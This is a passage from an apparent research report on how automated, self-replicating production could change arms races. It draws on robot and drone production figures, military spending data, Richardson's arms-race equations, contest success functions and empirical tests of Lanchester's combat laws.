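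China installed 354,000 of the new robots, about nine times as many as the United States. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese suppliers provided 55 per cent of them. Installations in China's metal and machinery industry, the closest to machines making machines, rose by 44 per cent to 78,700. But the Federation forecasts that the Chinese market overall will grow by only 5 to 10 per cent a year through 2029.

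The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, though estimates differ widely. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one research firm's count of 19,100 and another's, Counterpoint's, of more than 22,000. *IDC* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports nearly 25,000, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) quotes an industry official's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone.

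Different definitions of a humanoid probably explain much of the difference. UBTECH reported selling 16,123 humanoids, but *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (Yang, 2026) puts UBTECH's share of Counterpoint's total at about 4.4 per cent, or roughly 970 robots. That is close to the 921 full-size models UBTECH sold. Adding the company's other 15,000 robots would bring Counterpoint's total to about 37,000.

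Growth is very rapid on any of these counts. The IDC figure is 5.3 times that of a year earlier, so shipments doubled about every five months. This is faster than Davidson and Hadshar expect self-replicating factories to double at first, but the growth in shipments has little to do with self-replication.

### Robots that build robots

Growth comes from self-replication only to the extent that it would continue with a fixed number of workers and a fixed supply of outside parts. A firm can also double its output by hiring more people, buying more parts or borrowing money to build a larger plant.

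By that test, humanoid robots contribute very little to their own production. Yang cites Counterpoint figures showing that more than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, education, research and data collection, and only 13 per cent, or about 2,900, went into manufacturing. If each of those 2,900 did the full job of an American worker on $40,000 a year, and all of them built robots, their labour would be worth about $115 million a year. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives revenue and shipment figures for AgiBot, the largest maker, that work out at about $31,000 per robot. At that price, $115 million would buy about 3,700 robots.

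Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that firms shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of the year, a yearly rate of over 50,000. Even on these generous assumptions, humanoids could account for only about 7 per cent of humanoid production. Ordinary industrial robots contribute more, but they too depend on people and parts bought from suppliers.

Gasgoo reports that UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, whose slogan is "robots making robots", can finish a robot every ten minutes and has a planned capacity of about 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots take less than 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. If the line ran day and night, it would produce more than 50,000 a year, given enough parts and customers. Much of the early gain from automation could come from running existing plants for more hours rather than building new ones.

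Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports the carmaker's claim that more than 80 per cent of the core processes on its humanoid robot line are automated. If the remaining fifth still needs as much labour per robot as before, a fixed workforce could make five times as many robots, which is a little over two doublings. The figure covers only XPeng's own line, not the firms that make the motors, chips and batteries. *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) reports that mass production will begin in January 2027 and that the first robots will work as sales assistants.

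### Drones and the extra demands of weapons

Military drone production shows that output can grow very fast in wartime without self-replication. In November 2025 Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters that Ukraine and Russia were each making about 4 million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million within two to three years. President Vladimir Putin had said that Russia made more than 1.5 million in 2024. If both figures for Russia are right, its production more than doubled in about a year. People assembled these drones, many from Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, so output could keep doubling only while more workers and parts were available.

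Weapons would also be harder to multiply than robots in an automated economy. Explosives and solid propellants come from chemical plants that have to stand well apart for safety, and adding machines does not shorten the time some propellants need to cure. New plants are also slow to build. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, and the plant the Army ordered in 2024 to resume production was due to open in 2028. A state whose drone factories doubled every year would have sixteen times as many after four years, but without explosives the extra drones could do little besides scout or jam.

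Undiscovered faults become a greater risk as production speeds up. If a fault takes six months to appear and output doubles every year, 29 per cent of all the weapons ever made will have left the factory in those six months. If output doubles every three months, the share is 75 per cent. A government can slow production until it has tested a design, or accept that much of its arsenal may share the same defect.

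Upkeep takes a smaller share of the arms budget during rapid growth than after it. Suppose that maintaining a weapon costs a tenth of its price each year. While the budget doubles every year, upkeep takes about an eighth of it, because most of the arsenal is new. Once the budget stops growing, upkeep takes a larger share each year, and it would take the whole budget if the arsenal were worth ten years' spending.

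Obsolescence reduces the value of an early stockpile still further. If the enemy learns to defeat each drone design within six months, a country that makes 4 million drones a year never has more than 2 million useful ones, and any lead in stored drones disappears in half a year. A lead in factories lasts for as long as the factories can switch to new designs.

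## What military budgets show about the limits of arms races

A state can also get more weapons without building new factories, by diverting more of its output from civilian use. Military budgets show how much states have been willing to divert. The most widely used figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Its *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* reports that governments spent $2,887 billion on the military in 2025, or 2.5 per cent of world GDP. The United States spent $954 billion and China an estimated $336 billion. World spending had risen by 41 per cent in real terms since 2016, and at that rate it doubles about every 18 years.

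Military spending as a share of GDP differs widely between countries. SIPRI (2026) gives 1.7 per cent for China, 3.1 for the United States, 7.5 for Russia and 40 for Ukraine, which spent 3.7 per cent in 2016. Some year-to-year changes come from accounting rules. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and American spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025 mainly because Washington allocated no new military aid to Ukraine through the defence budget.

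### Burdens in peace and in total war

The burden was also low before 1914, even in Germany, which was racing Britain to build battleships. MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets and has compiled historical figures, puts the German burden at about 4 per cent of gross national product (GNP), though historians treat figures from that period with caution. By 1938 Germany's burden was 17 per cent, and its military spending had risen more than sixteenfold in five years.

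The Second World War pushed burdens far higher. The economic historian Mark Harrison gives these figures in a lecture, *World War II* (Harrison, 2019):

| State | Burden in 1939 | Highest burden |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1% | 42% (1943 and 1944) |
| Britain | 15% | 55% (1943) |
| Germany | 23% | 70% (1943) |
| Italy | 8% | 23% (1941) |
| Japan | 22% | 76% (1944) |
| Soviet Union | 17% (1940) | 61% (1942 and 1943) |

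The Soviet figures use constant prices, which measure changes in the volume of military output, while the other figures use current prices, which measure how much else a country was willing to give up for its military.

Richer countries generally mobilised a larger share of their resources, and so did countries close to the fighting. The Soviet Union was poor but mobilised far more than its income would predict. Harrison judges that the Soviet economy was so overextended in 1942 that it nearly collapsed, and that excessive mobilisation brought down the German and Japanese economies in 1945. An economy that runs on human labour therefore seems able to devote at most between half and three-quarters of its output to war, and few states could sustain that for long.

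Ukraine's 40 per cent is below that ceiling, but the country's partners gave or lent $52.2 billion to support its state budget in 2025, about a quarter of its GDP. Without that money, Ukraine would have had to cut its army, its civilian services or both.

Military spending fell as a share of GDP over the long run after 1945. Our World in Data's *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel* (2018) puts the world figure at 6 per cent in 1960 and just over 2 per cent at the time of publication. According to estimates on the economics blog Conversable Economist, the world economy has grown by about 180 per cent in the last 30 years, while military spending has grown by about 120 per cent since its low point in the mid-1990s. China's military spending rose by 62 per cent between 2016 and 2025, but stayed the same as a share of GDP because the economy grew just as fast.

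### How much the Soviet Union spent

The Cold War figures are least certain for the Soviet Union. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) compares estimates of Soviet defence spending for 1980. The budget Moscow published at the time implied 2.8 per cent of GNP. SIPRI's estimate was 7.9 per cent, which matches the figure Soviet officials released in 1989. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated 15.2 per cent, and the highest estimate from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency was 17.3 per cent.

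The published budget was so low because it covered mainly the pay and running costs of the armed forces. Officials put weapons purchases and military research under spending on the national economy. The CIA ignored the published budget, counted the weapons and activities it could detect, and priced them. Its critics argued that it treated too much of the rise in weapons prices as inflation and so missed improvements in quality. The agency revised its estimate for 1970 upwards after a figure of 50 billion roubles, more than twice its estimate, reached the West. Harrison also describes a Soviet document from 1981 that points to higher spending than any of these estimates, but he could not confirm that it was genuine.

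Even without the official figure of 2.8 per cent, the estimates for 1980 differ by a factor of more than two. The United States could tolerate that uncertainty because neither side's arsenal could double in a year. If both sides' output doubled every year, an error of that size would mean misjudging a rival's progress by more than a year.

### What makes a government spend more

Defence economists usually treat a government as dividing national income between security and everything else. Its security depends on its own forces and those of its rivals and allies. Military spending then depends on income, the threat, what allies contribute and the price of military strength.

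A simple version shows how these fit together. It is an original illustration, though its form is standard in economics. Let Y be national income, p the price of a unit of military strength, and N the number of units a state needs to offset its rivals after counting its allies' help. Suppose the government pays for N first and then spends a share v of its remaining income on extra strength. Its military burden is

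m = v + (1 − v)pN/Y

If v is 1 per cent and offsetting the threat costs 1.5 per cent of income, the burden is 2.5 per cent. For the burden to reach 40 per cent, that cost has to rise to 39 per cent.

Now let two identical states face each other, each needing to offset a fraction d of the other's strength. Both burdens settle at

m = v/(1 − (1 − v)d)

| Fraction of the rival's strength to offset, d | Burden of each state |
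|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.985 | 40% |

This helps explain why burdens stay low in peacetime. At d = 0.6, each state would spend 1 per cent if it had no rival, and the rivalry multiplies that by 2.5. If war is close and each side believes it must match nearly everything the other has, the multiplier becomes very large. Income and price do not appear in the formula, so if both economies grow a thousandfold, both arsenals grow by the same factor and the burden stays at 2.5 per cent.

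In *Determining Military Expenditures* (2009), Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith used data for 136 countries from 1988 to 2003 to estimate how military spending responds to income and other factors. They found an income elasticity slightly below one, meaning that a country whose income rises by 10 per cent raises military spending by a little under 10 per cent. War raised spending, while democracy and a larger population lowered it. The researchers suggest that population has this effect because extra people may add to civilian needs faster than to security needs.

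Rivals' spending had a small effect, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The total spending of a country's "security web", meaning its neighbours and other states that affect its security, had a clear positive effect. One possible reason is that governments copy their neighbours' purchases of new equipment whether or not they feel threatened.

The danger of war may be a better measure of threat than a rival's budget. In *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) estimated each country's yearly risk of a deadly military dispute with another state and used it to explain military spending in 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. Each extra percentage point of risk raised spending by 3 per cent. If that effect compounds, a 20-point increase in risk would raise spending by about 80 per cent. Even going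 from no risk to near certainty would raise it only about nineteenfold, although this extrapolates far beyond ordinary peacetime conditions.

Neither study includes the price of military strength as an explanatory variable. This seriously limits their use in predicting the effect of automation, since cheap robots would change that price directly.

### Tests of Richardson's equations

According to Smith, Richardson took the exponential growth of the two European alliances' military spending in 1908–14 as support for his equations. He estimated k − a at 0.73 a year, which means that the part of the alliances' combined spending above the model's resting point doubled in less than a year.

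The evidence is thin, however. Budgets for 1909–13 give only four yearly increases, and Richardson fitted both the slope and the position of his line to them. Only the difference between the reaction and fatigue coefficients can be estimated from the total, so a reaction coefficient of 0.8 with fatigue of 0.07 fits as well as 1.5 with 0.77. Richardson also noted that arms races had not preceded some other wars.

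*From the great illusion to the Great War* (Eloranta, 2007) studied a longer period, 1870–1913, and found more complicated reactions. The great powers responded both to the states they saw as enemies and to possible allies. Restraint by Britain and the United States encouraged other states to spend more, whereas in Richardson's equations restraint by one state can only reduce its rivals' spending.

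The best evidence for a stable action-reaction process came from India and Pakistan. Smith reports that their spending in constant dollars followed such a pattern from 1962 to 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. This is plausible, because a state that relies on a small nuclear force for security has less reason to match its rival's tanks. But even the earlier pattern is disputed. Dunne and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Oren in which the apparent race disappears once hostility between the two countries is accounted for. They add that repeated attempts to find a race between Greece and Turkey produced no clear evidence, and that results for the Cold War superpowers depend heavily on how researchers specify the equations.

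Dunne and Smith (2007) reviewed this literature in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* and, in Smith's summary, found limited evidence that stable equations of Richardson's type describe military spending over time. Most other surveys agree. Dunne and Smith argue that how strongly rivals react to each other is unlikely to stay constant, and that two rivals cannot be studied apart from the states around them. They also suspect that races in quality between unlike opponents, such as a government and a rebel group, may matter more than races in quantity, which economists find easier to measure.

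The effect of a rival's behaviour on a country's arms is hard to measure, partly because last year's arms very strongly predict this year's and leave little else to explain. Researchers can also choose among military budgets, spending as a share of GDP and warhead counts, and among several exchange rates. Smith warns that someone who tries enough combinations can find one that confirms a prior belief.

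### Why reaction is hard to detect

The deeper difficulty is that different causes can produce the same data, so the data cannot show which one was at work. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Suppose states A and B each start with 100 units of arms, and each adds 30 per cent of the other's arsenal every year. Both arsenals then grow at 30 per cent a year. They would grow at the same rate if the states ignored each other, but generals and arms firms in each persuaded the government to add 30 per cent to its own arsenal every year. The same would happen if both states were reacting to a third whose arms were growing at that rate.

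Researchers can separate these cases only if something changes one state's arms for reasons unrelated to its rival. Suppose a financial crisis freezes B's arsenal at 100 units. If A is reacting to B, it now adds 30 units a year. If A's growth comes from within, it keeps compounding:

| Years after B stops | A, if reacting to B | A, if driven from within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 135 |
| 5 | 250 | 448 |

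After one year, the difference is too small to distinguish from the errors in ordinary budget data. It becomes obvious after five years, but everything else rarely stays the same for that long during a crisis.

This matters for policy because an agreement that slows one state's build-up will slow the other's only if the states are reacting to each other. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, thought that the histories of individual weapons supported the view that each state's build-up is driven from within.

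Self-replicating production would add another internal source of arms growth. In the earlier equations with equal coefficients, total arms grow at rate k − a + r, so a rise in the reproduction rate, r, has the same effect on the total as an equal rise in the reaction coefficient, k. A state whose factories were simply multiplying could therefore appear to its rival to be reacting with great hostility. The balance between the two states is a better clue than the total, because the surplus as a share of total arms shrinks at rate 2k regardless of r. But a follower that copies the leader's machines also closes the gap, so fast convergence would not prove that the two states were reacting to each other.

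### A factor of sixteen, available once

A state that raises its military spending from 2.5 to 40 per cent of GDP spends sixteen times as much from the same economy, an increase that would otherwise take four doublings of output. If the world economy keeps growing at 3.5 per cent a year, four doublings will take about 80 years, so mobilisation matters far more than growth in any war that comes soon. If factories double every year, growth will produce the same increase in four years.

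Mobilisation can also be quick. The American burden rose roughly fifteenfold, from 2 per cent in 1940 to 31 per cent in 1942. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a one-year doubling time would give only a fourfold increase in the same period. A country with ordinary factories could therefore outproduce an automated rival at first, if it converted its civilian industry as fast as the United States did.

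But a country can do this only once, because after reaching 40 per cent of output it could raise that share by at most another factor of 2.5, even if its people consumed nothing. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One stops growing and immediately starts spending 40 per cent of its output on its military, while the other spends 2.5 per cent and doubles in size every year. Their yearly military spending is equal after four years, and the growing economy has spent more in total after about six.

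The growing state could also mobilise, but this would slow its growth. Consider an economy that would double every year if it reinvested all its output. If it spent 40 per cent of output on the military and reinvested the rest, it would double every 20 months. A rival with the same type of economy and a military burden of 2.5 per cent would overtake it in annual weapons production after about 11 years, provided the rival survived that long against an opponent that began with sixteen times its military output.

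Building arms factories faster than they can be supplied has failed before. Harrison quotes the German minister Karl Helfferich complaining in 1917 that new arms plants stood idle for lack of coal and labour. American officers gave a similar warning about equipment and raw materials in March 1942. Robots would solve the labour shortage but not the coal shortage, so a state that reinvested everything in new plants could repeat the German mistake on a larger scale.

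### How long a follower could keep up

The demand formula also shows what happens if only one economy grows. Suppose that v is 1 per cent, that each state still has to offset 60 per cent of the other's strength, and that weapons cost both the same:

| Leader's economy relative to follower's | Leader's burden | Follower's burden | Leader's spending relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.0 |
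| 4 | 1.8% | 5.2% | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 16% | 1.6 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 60% | 1.7 |

The military balance hardly changes for a long time, even as the follower's economy falls far behind the leader's. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's income can keep the military ratio within 1.6 to one by spending 16 per cent of its income on its military. To hold that ratio, it must spend 40 per cent, as Ukraine did, when the leader is 42 times as rich, and 76 per cent, as Japan did, when the leader is 81 times as rich. Beyond an income ratio of about 107, even spending all its income would not be enough. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader's income doubles every year and the follower's does not grow, the income ratio reaches 42 after 5.4 years, 81 after 6.3 years and 107 after 6.7 years.

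Here the weaker state's income limits how far it can react to its rival, whereas in Richardson's model it can always react in full. The ratio of the two states' spending looks stable until shortly before the weaker state can no longer keep up. The share of income it spends on its military gives a much earlier warning than the size of its forces.

The table assumes that the leader spends less than 2 per cent. If it spent 10 per cent, the follower would reach 76 per cent when the leader was only 13 times as rich. Cheaper weapons for the leader would have a similar effect. If its automated plants made each unit of strength for a tenth of the follower's cost, the follower would reach 40 per cent when the leader was four times as rich, instead of 42 times.

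### Would cheap robots raise or lower the burden?

Cheap robotic labour would lower the cost of military strength, since robots need no wages, barracks or pensions. Whether military spending would also fall as a share of GDP depends on how much more strength governments buy. Suppose the price falls by 90 per cent and spending starts at 2.5 per cent of GDP. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, governments buy about three times as much strength and spending falls to 0.8 per cent of GDP. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much and spending rises to 7.9 per cent. No one has measured this elasticity for such a large fall in price.

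Robots would also make houses, cars and food cheaper, which weakens the effect. The military burden depends on the price of military strength relative to everything else. If all prices fell by the same proportion, a government could buy more of everything but would have no new reason to change the share it spends on its military.

A stronger reason to expect a higher burden is that robots add to output without adding citizens who need schools, hospitals and pensions. If Dunne and colleagues are right that extra people push governments towards civilian spending, an economy with a thousand times the output and the same population would have far more to spare for arms. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth*, a study of five great powers, considers ambition, fear and legitimacy as motives for raising military spending. Demand models capture fear through the threat variable, but a government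 with a sudden, vast surplus might be more tempted to act on the other two.

Our World in Data's *Military spending as a share of GDP* (2025) describes a measure by Barnum and colleagues that compares military spending with surplus domestic product, the output left after meeting a population's basic needs. On this measure, the military burdens of poor countries are much higher than their spending as a share of GDP suggests. Automation would narrow this gap, because almost all the extra output would be surplus.

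The ceiling in total war would rise as well, but this would add less to military output than economic growth would. Suppose civilians need at least a quarter of today's output, so the state can take three-quarters. If output doubled three times with no growth in population, civilians would need only 3 per cent and the state could take 97. The higher ceiling would multiply military output by 1.3, while economic growth would multiply it by eight.

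Harrison describes a model, in the spirit of work by Murray Wolfson, in which such limits cause the Soviet collapse. An economy has to replace its worn-out capital, keep its people loyal and match its rival's forces. If the rival grows faster, the three requirements eventually add up to more than the economy can produce. Harrison doubts that this explains the actual collapse, because such limits are rarely sharp and Mikhail Gorbachev chose to lower the military requirement before the economy began to collapse. Governments in the follower's position may also give way long before they reach 76 per cent.

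A state that does not expect war soon has a strong reason to let its military burden fall during rapid growth, because it will end up with more weapons if it builds machines first. A low burden in that period would therefore be poor evidence of peaceful intentions.

### When prices fall quickly

Spending is already an uncertain guide to military strength. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, calculated that the United States outspent Russia about tenfold at market exchange rates but only fourfold after allowing for what money buys in each country. By SIPRI's figures, the ratio at market rates was down to five to one in 2025. Loose definitions can also make spending figures misleading. NATO's new target of 5 per cent of GDP includes 1.5 per cent for loosely defined "security-related" spending, and Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily. SIPRI warns that such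 inflated figures could distort judgements about the balance of forces.

Falling weapon prices make military budgets a much worse guide to how many weapons a country produces. In 2025 Russia's military spending rose by 5.9 per cent in real terms, while its reported drone production more than doubled. SIPRI notes that Russia has turned to large numbers of cheap weapons, partly to replace lost aircraft and armoured vehicles, though sanctions have raised the cost of some imported parts.

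Suppose a state spends $100 million a year on infantry and $100 million on drones at $10,000 each. Four years later a drone costs a sixteenth as much. The state spends the same amount on each and gets the same infantry, but it buys 160,000 drones instead of 10,000. Its military output has then grown by

| Method | Measured growth over four years |
|---|---|
| Current prices | none |
| Prices of the last year | 88% |
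| Prices of the first year | 750% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and none measures the change in fighting power. The first shows that the state is sacrificing no more than before. The other two differ so widely because one values the extra drones at $625 each and the other at $10,000. Disputes over Soviet spending included arguments about the same effect, although prices changed far more slowly then.

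A state-owned robot industry could make even current spending hard to interpret. The Soviet budget recorded conscripts at their pay, which was far below civilian wages, so it understated what the army cost the economy. A budget that counted only a robot army's electricity and spare parts would understate its cost in the same way. A rival would learn more from counts of factories, power stations and machine tools than from the budget.

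### Growth without workers

Past budgets are also a poor guide to how a military burden would affect growth in an automated economy. The studies Harrison reviewed found a weak positive link, a weak negative link or no link between peacetime defence spending and growth. One explanation is that governments often pay for arms by reducing consumption rather than investment. Another is that cutting investment slows growth only temporarily. With fewer machines, each additional one adds more to output, and the economy eventually returns to its old growth rate, though with lower output than it would otherwise have had.

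The second explanation depends on diminishing returns. When machines need workers, a country with fewer machines per worker gets more from each machine. The AK model has no diminishing returns, so lost investment lowers the growth rate for as long as the burden lasts. So the weak effects in past data are no reason to expect a weak effect when machines reproduce without workers.

The income elasticities have a similar weakness. Economists estimated them from countries whose incomes grew by a few per cent a year and whose populations were growing too. Small errors in the elasticity become large over a thousandfold expansion. With an elasticity of 0.95, a military burden of 2.5 per cent would fall to 1.8 per cent, but with an elasticity of 0.8 it would fall to 0.6 per cent.

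The record also does not show how budget offices would behave if output doubled within a single budget year. Last year's military spending is usually the best guide to this year's, so many governments evidently start from the old figure and adjust it. If a ministry kept its spending constant in an economy that doubled every year, military spending would halve as a share of output each year, even though no one had decided to disarm. After four years, a share of 2.5 per cent would fall to 0.16 per cent, and a rival that had kept its share constant would be buying sixteen times as many weapons.

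## From more weapons to victory

The value of a lead in weapons depends on how the size of each force affects losses in combat. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described two possible relationships between force size and losses, and many combat models still use his equations.

### Lanchester's laws

Suppose state A sends x units into a battle and state B sends y. If every unit can aim at an enemy from a distance, A's losses depend only on how many units B has firing, and B's losses only on how many A has:

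dx/dt = −βy

dy/dt = −αx

Here α is the number of enemy units that one of A's units destroys in a day, and β is the corresponding number for B. Dividing one equation by the other gives αx dx = βy dy, so αx² − βy² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, A still has units when B has none. This is the square law, in which a side's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number.

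The linear law applies when both sides fire blindly into an area. Each shell is likely to hit more in a crowded area, so each side's losses are proportional to the product xy. Dividing one loss rate by the other cancels this product, so αx − βy stays constant. A side's strength is then its quality multiplied by its numbers. Lanchester also applied the linear law to ancient battles, which he saw as a series of duels.

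If A has 110 units and B has 100 of equal quality, A wins with 10 units left under the linear law and √(110² − 100²), or about 46, under the square law.

| Starting ratio | Winner keeps, linear law | Winner keeps, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 9% | 42% |
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 87% |
| 4 to 1 | 75% | 97% |

These percentages stay the same if both armies are a thousand times larger, so under either law a runaway race does not make a given ratio more decisive. But the winner is left with 46,000 units instead of 46, which matters if those units have to occupy a country whose size has not changed.

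A force gets the square law's advantage from numbers only if all its units can fight at once. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives an example in which the red side has twice as many units and each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins, because its strength is 4 to green's 3. But if green fights the two halves of the red force one after the other, it destroys both and still has nearly 60 per cent of its units. Splitting a force into N equal parts that fight separately divides its strength by N. MacKay also shows that when a few highly effective units face a much larger force, the early fighting can follow the linear law even with aimed fire, because the larger force's units cannot all fight at once.

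### Production during the war

Lanchester's equations leave out reinforcements, which an automated industry would supply. The following example, original to this report, adds them. Suppose A makes 11 units a month and B makes 10, each side starts with 105, and each unit destroys a tenth of an enemy unit a month. Under the square law, the combined forces stay at 210 units, while A's lead grows faster the larger it gets. B runs out of units after about 31 months. If A makes 20 units a month to B's 10, and both start with 150, B lasts only 14 months.

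Under the linear law, with the same initial losses, A's surplus grows by one unit a month. After 31 months A has about 121 units and B has 90. B's losses fall as its force shrinks, so it can go on fighting for years. A 10 per cent lead in production, which wins the war under the other law, therefore increases A's advantage only slowly under this one.

### The chance of winning

In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins. A contest success function allows for luck, and its most common version depends on the ratio of the two forces. A's chance of winning is

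x^m / (x^m + y^m)

where m measures how strongly the outcome responds to relative numbers.

| m | A leads 1.1 to 1 | A leads 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% |

Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) points out that the certain outcome in Lanchester's model is the limit of this formula as m goes to infinity. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe four ways to derive the ratio form, including from axioms and from random shocks. The value of m for a real war still has to come from data.

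Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the forces:

1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k measures how much each extra unit counts. With k = 0.04, the value in Hirshleifer's examples, the two forms diverge as arsenals grow:

| A's units | B's units | A's chance, ratio form (m = 1) | A's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 52% | 60% |
| 1,100 | 1,000 | 52% | 98% |
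| 11,000 | 10,000 | 52% | almost 100% |

Multiplying both forces by ten changes nothing in the ratio form, because the tens cancel. In the difference form, it turns a surplus of 10 units into a surplus of 100, so a runaway race would produce a decisive lead by itself, even if both states doubled at the same speed.

That conclusion depends on k staying fixed while the arsenals grow. If k falls in inverse proportion to their size, the difference form gives the same answer at every scale, like the ratio form. If a war consists of many independent small fights, the effect of luck grows only with the square root of their number, and k should fall in inverse proportion to that square root. A lead of 1.1 to 1 then gives a 78 per cent chance of victory after tenfold growth and 98 per cent after a hundredfold. A small lead still becomes decisive, but it takes twice as many doublings as with a fixed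 k.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that stay equally effective. He preferred the difference form where the losing side has refuges, information is poor and the victor tires. The loser of such a war may keep something, and the difference form allows for this. Under it, a state with no weapons keeps about 2 per cent of the prize against 100 enemy units, but practically nothing against 1,000. If refuges such as mountains and tunnels protect the weaker side, it is odd that they should stop doing so when both arsenals grow. The difference form is therefore more convincing for forces near the size at which someone has estimated k than for forces a thousand times larger.

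Unarmed peace cannot last in the ratio form, because the first state to buy a single weapon takes the whole prize. In the difference form, it can last if the prize is worth no more than 4/k times the cost of a unit, or 100 times when k = 0.04. If automation cut the cost of a unit by 90 per cent and k did not change, the largest prize compatible with peace would also fall by 90 per cent. The difference form also allows one side to submit while the other arms. In Hirshleifer's example, a player who values the prize at 400 commits about 66 units, and a rival who values it at 100 does best to commit none and accept a 7 per cent share.

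### Testing the laws on battles

To test Lanchester's laws, researchers usually fit a general equation that includes both:

dx/dt = −βx^q y^p

A side's strength then depends on its numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. This exponent is 2 for the square law, 1 for the linear law and 0 for a "logarithmic" law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as they would if disease caused most of the losses. R² measures how well a model fits the data. It is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse.

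The best result for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, the Japanese island that American forces captured in 1945. The Americans began with 54,000 troops and later landed 19,000 more against 21,500 defenders. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data* (Stymfal, 2022) reports an R² of 0.994 for the square law, 0.941 for the logarithmic law and 0.903 for the linear law. When both exponents were fitted freely, the best values were p = 1.05 and q = 0, which is almost exactly the square law.

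This is weaker support than it looks. Stymfal fitted the number of Americans still in action, which follows a fairly smooth curve that many equations can match. A wide range of exponents gave an R² above 0.99. Nobody recorded Japanese losses day by day. The choice of law also changes the explanation of the battle. Under the square law, each defender was about five times as effective as each attacker, and the Americans won because they had more troops. Under the linear law, the two sides were almost exactly equal in effectiveness.

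Kursk, the German–Soviet tank battle of 1943, is a harder test because there are daily records for both sides. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, combined troops, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into a single measure of strength. The equations fitted much better when Dinges counted only the units that were actually fighting. For those units the results were:

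| Method | p | q | Exponent on numbers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Linear law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Grid search for the best p and q | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Regression for the best p and q | 0.57 | 1.69 | −0.1 | 0.55 |

The last two rows cover the same two weeks, but numbers matter enormously in one and not at all in the other. Both fit worse than the linear law, which was among the options, so neither method found the best values. Dinges acknowledges this problem with the regression.

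*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) analysed the same battle and favoured the logarithmic law. On days when the Soviets had more troops relative to the Germans, they also lost more men relative to the Germans, with a correlation of 0.70. The square law implies the opposite. Soviet losses followed the weight of German small-arms fire multiplied by the number of Soviet troops, but for most of the battle, the amount the Germans fired was unrelated to how many soldiers they had. Similarly, the number of drones in a depot could be a poor guide to how many attack on a given day.

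The results for the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 are no clearer. One early study supported the linear law, while Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted the whole campaign. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, concluded that none of the three laws fits either battle well or consistently fits better than the others. The Dupuy Institute, which helped build the Kursk database, says that the equations failed. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports much better fits at Kursk and Iwo Jima from a modified equation, but fitting two past battles cannot show whether the equation would predict a new one.

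The exponent determines how far better weapons can make up for smaller numbers. MacKay cites an analysis of a range of battles by Hartley with p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, which gives an exponent of 0.7. The table shows how many times better the smaller side's units must be for an even fight:

| Exponent on numbers | Outnumbered 2 to 1 | Outnumbered 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 4 | 16 |
| 1 (linear law) | 2 | 4 |
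| 0.7 (Hartley's fit) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 0 (logarithmic law) | 1 | 1 |

If two states start with equal arsenals, and one doubles its arsenal every 12 months while the other takes 15, the first will have four times as many weapons after ten years. To match it, the slower state would need weapons sixteen times as good under the square law, but less than three times as good under Hartley's fit.

### Terrain and the use of forces

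At Kursk, the kind of fighting explained losses as well as the numbers did. Pincombe and colleagues describe a study by Lucas and Dinges that divided the battle into four phases, including German attacks on prepared defences and the German withdrawal. This raised the R² of all three laws to about 0.8. A model that ignored numbers and used only the average losses in each phase also reached about 0.8.

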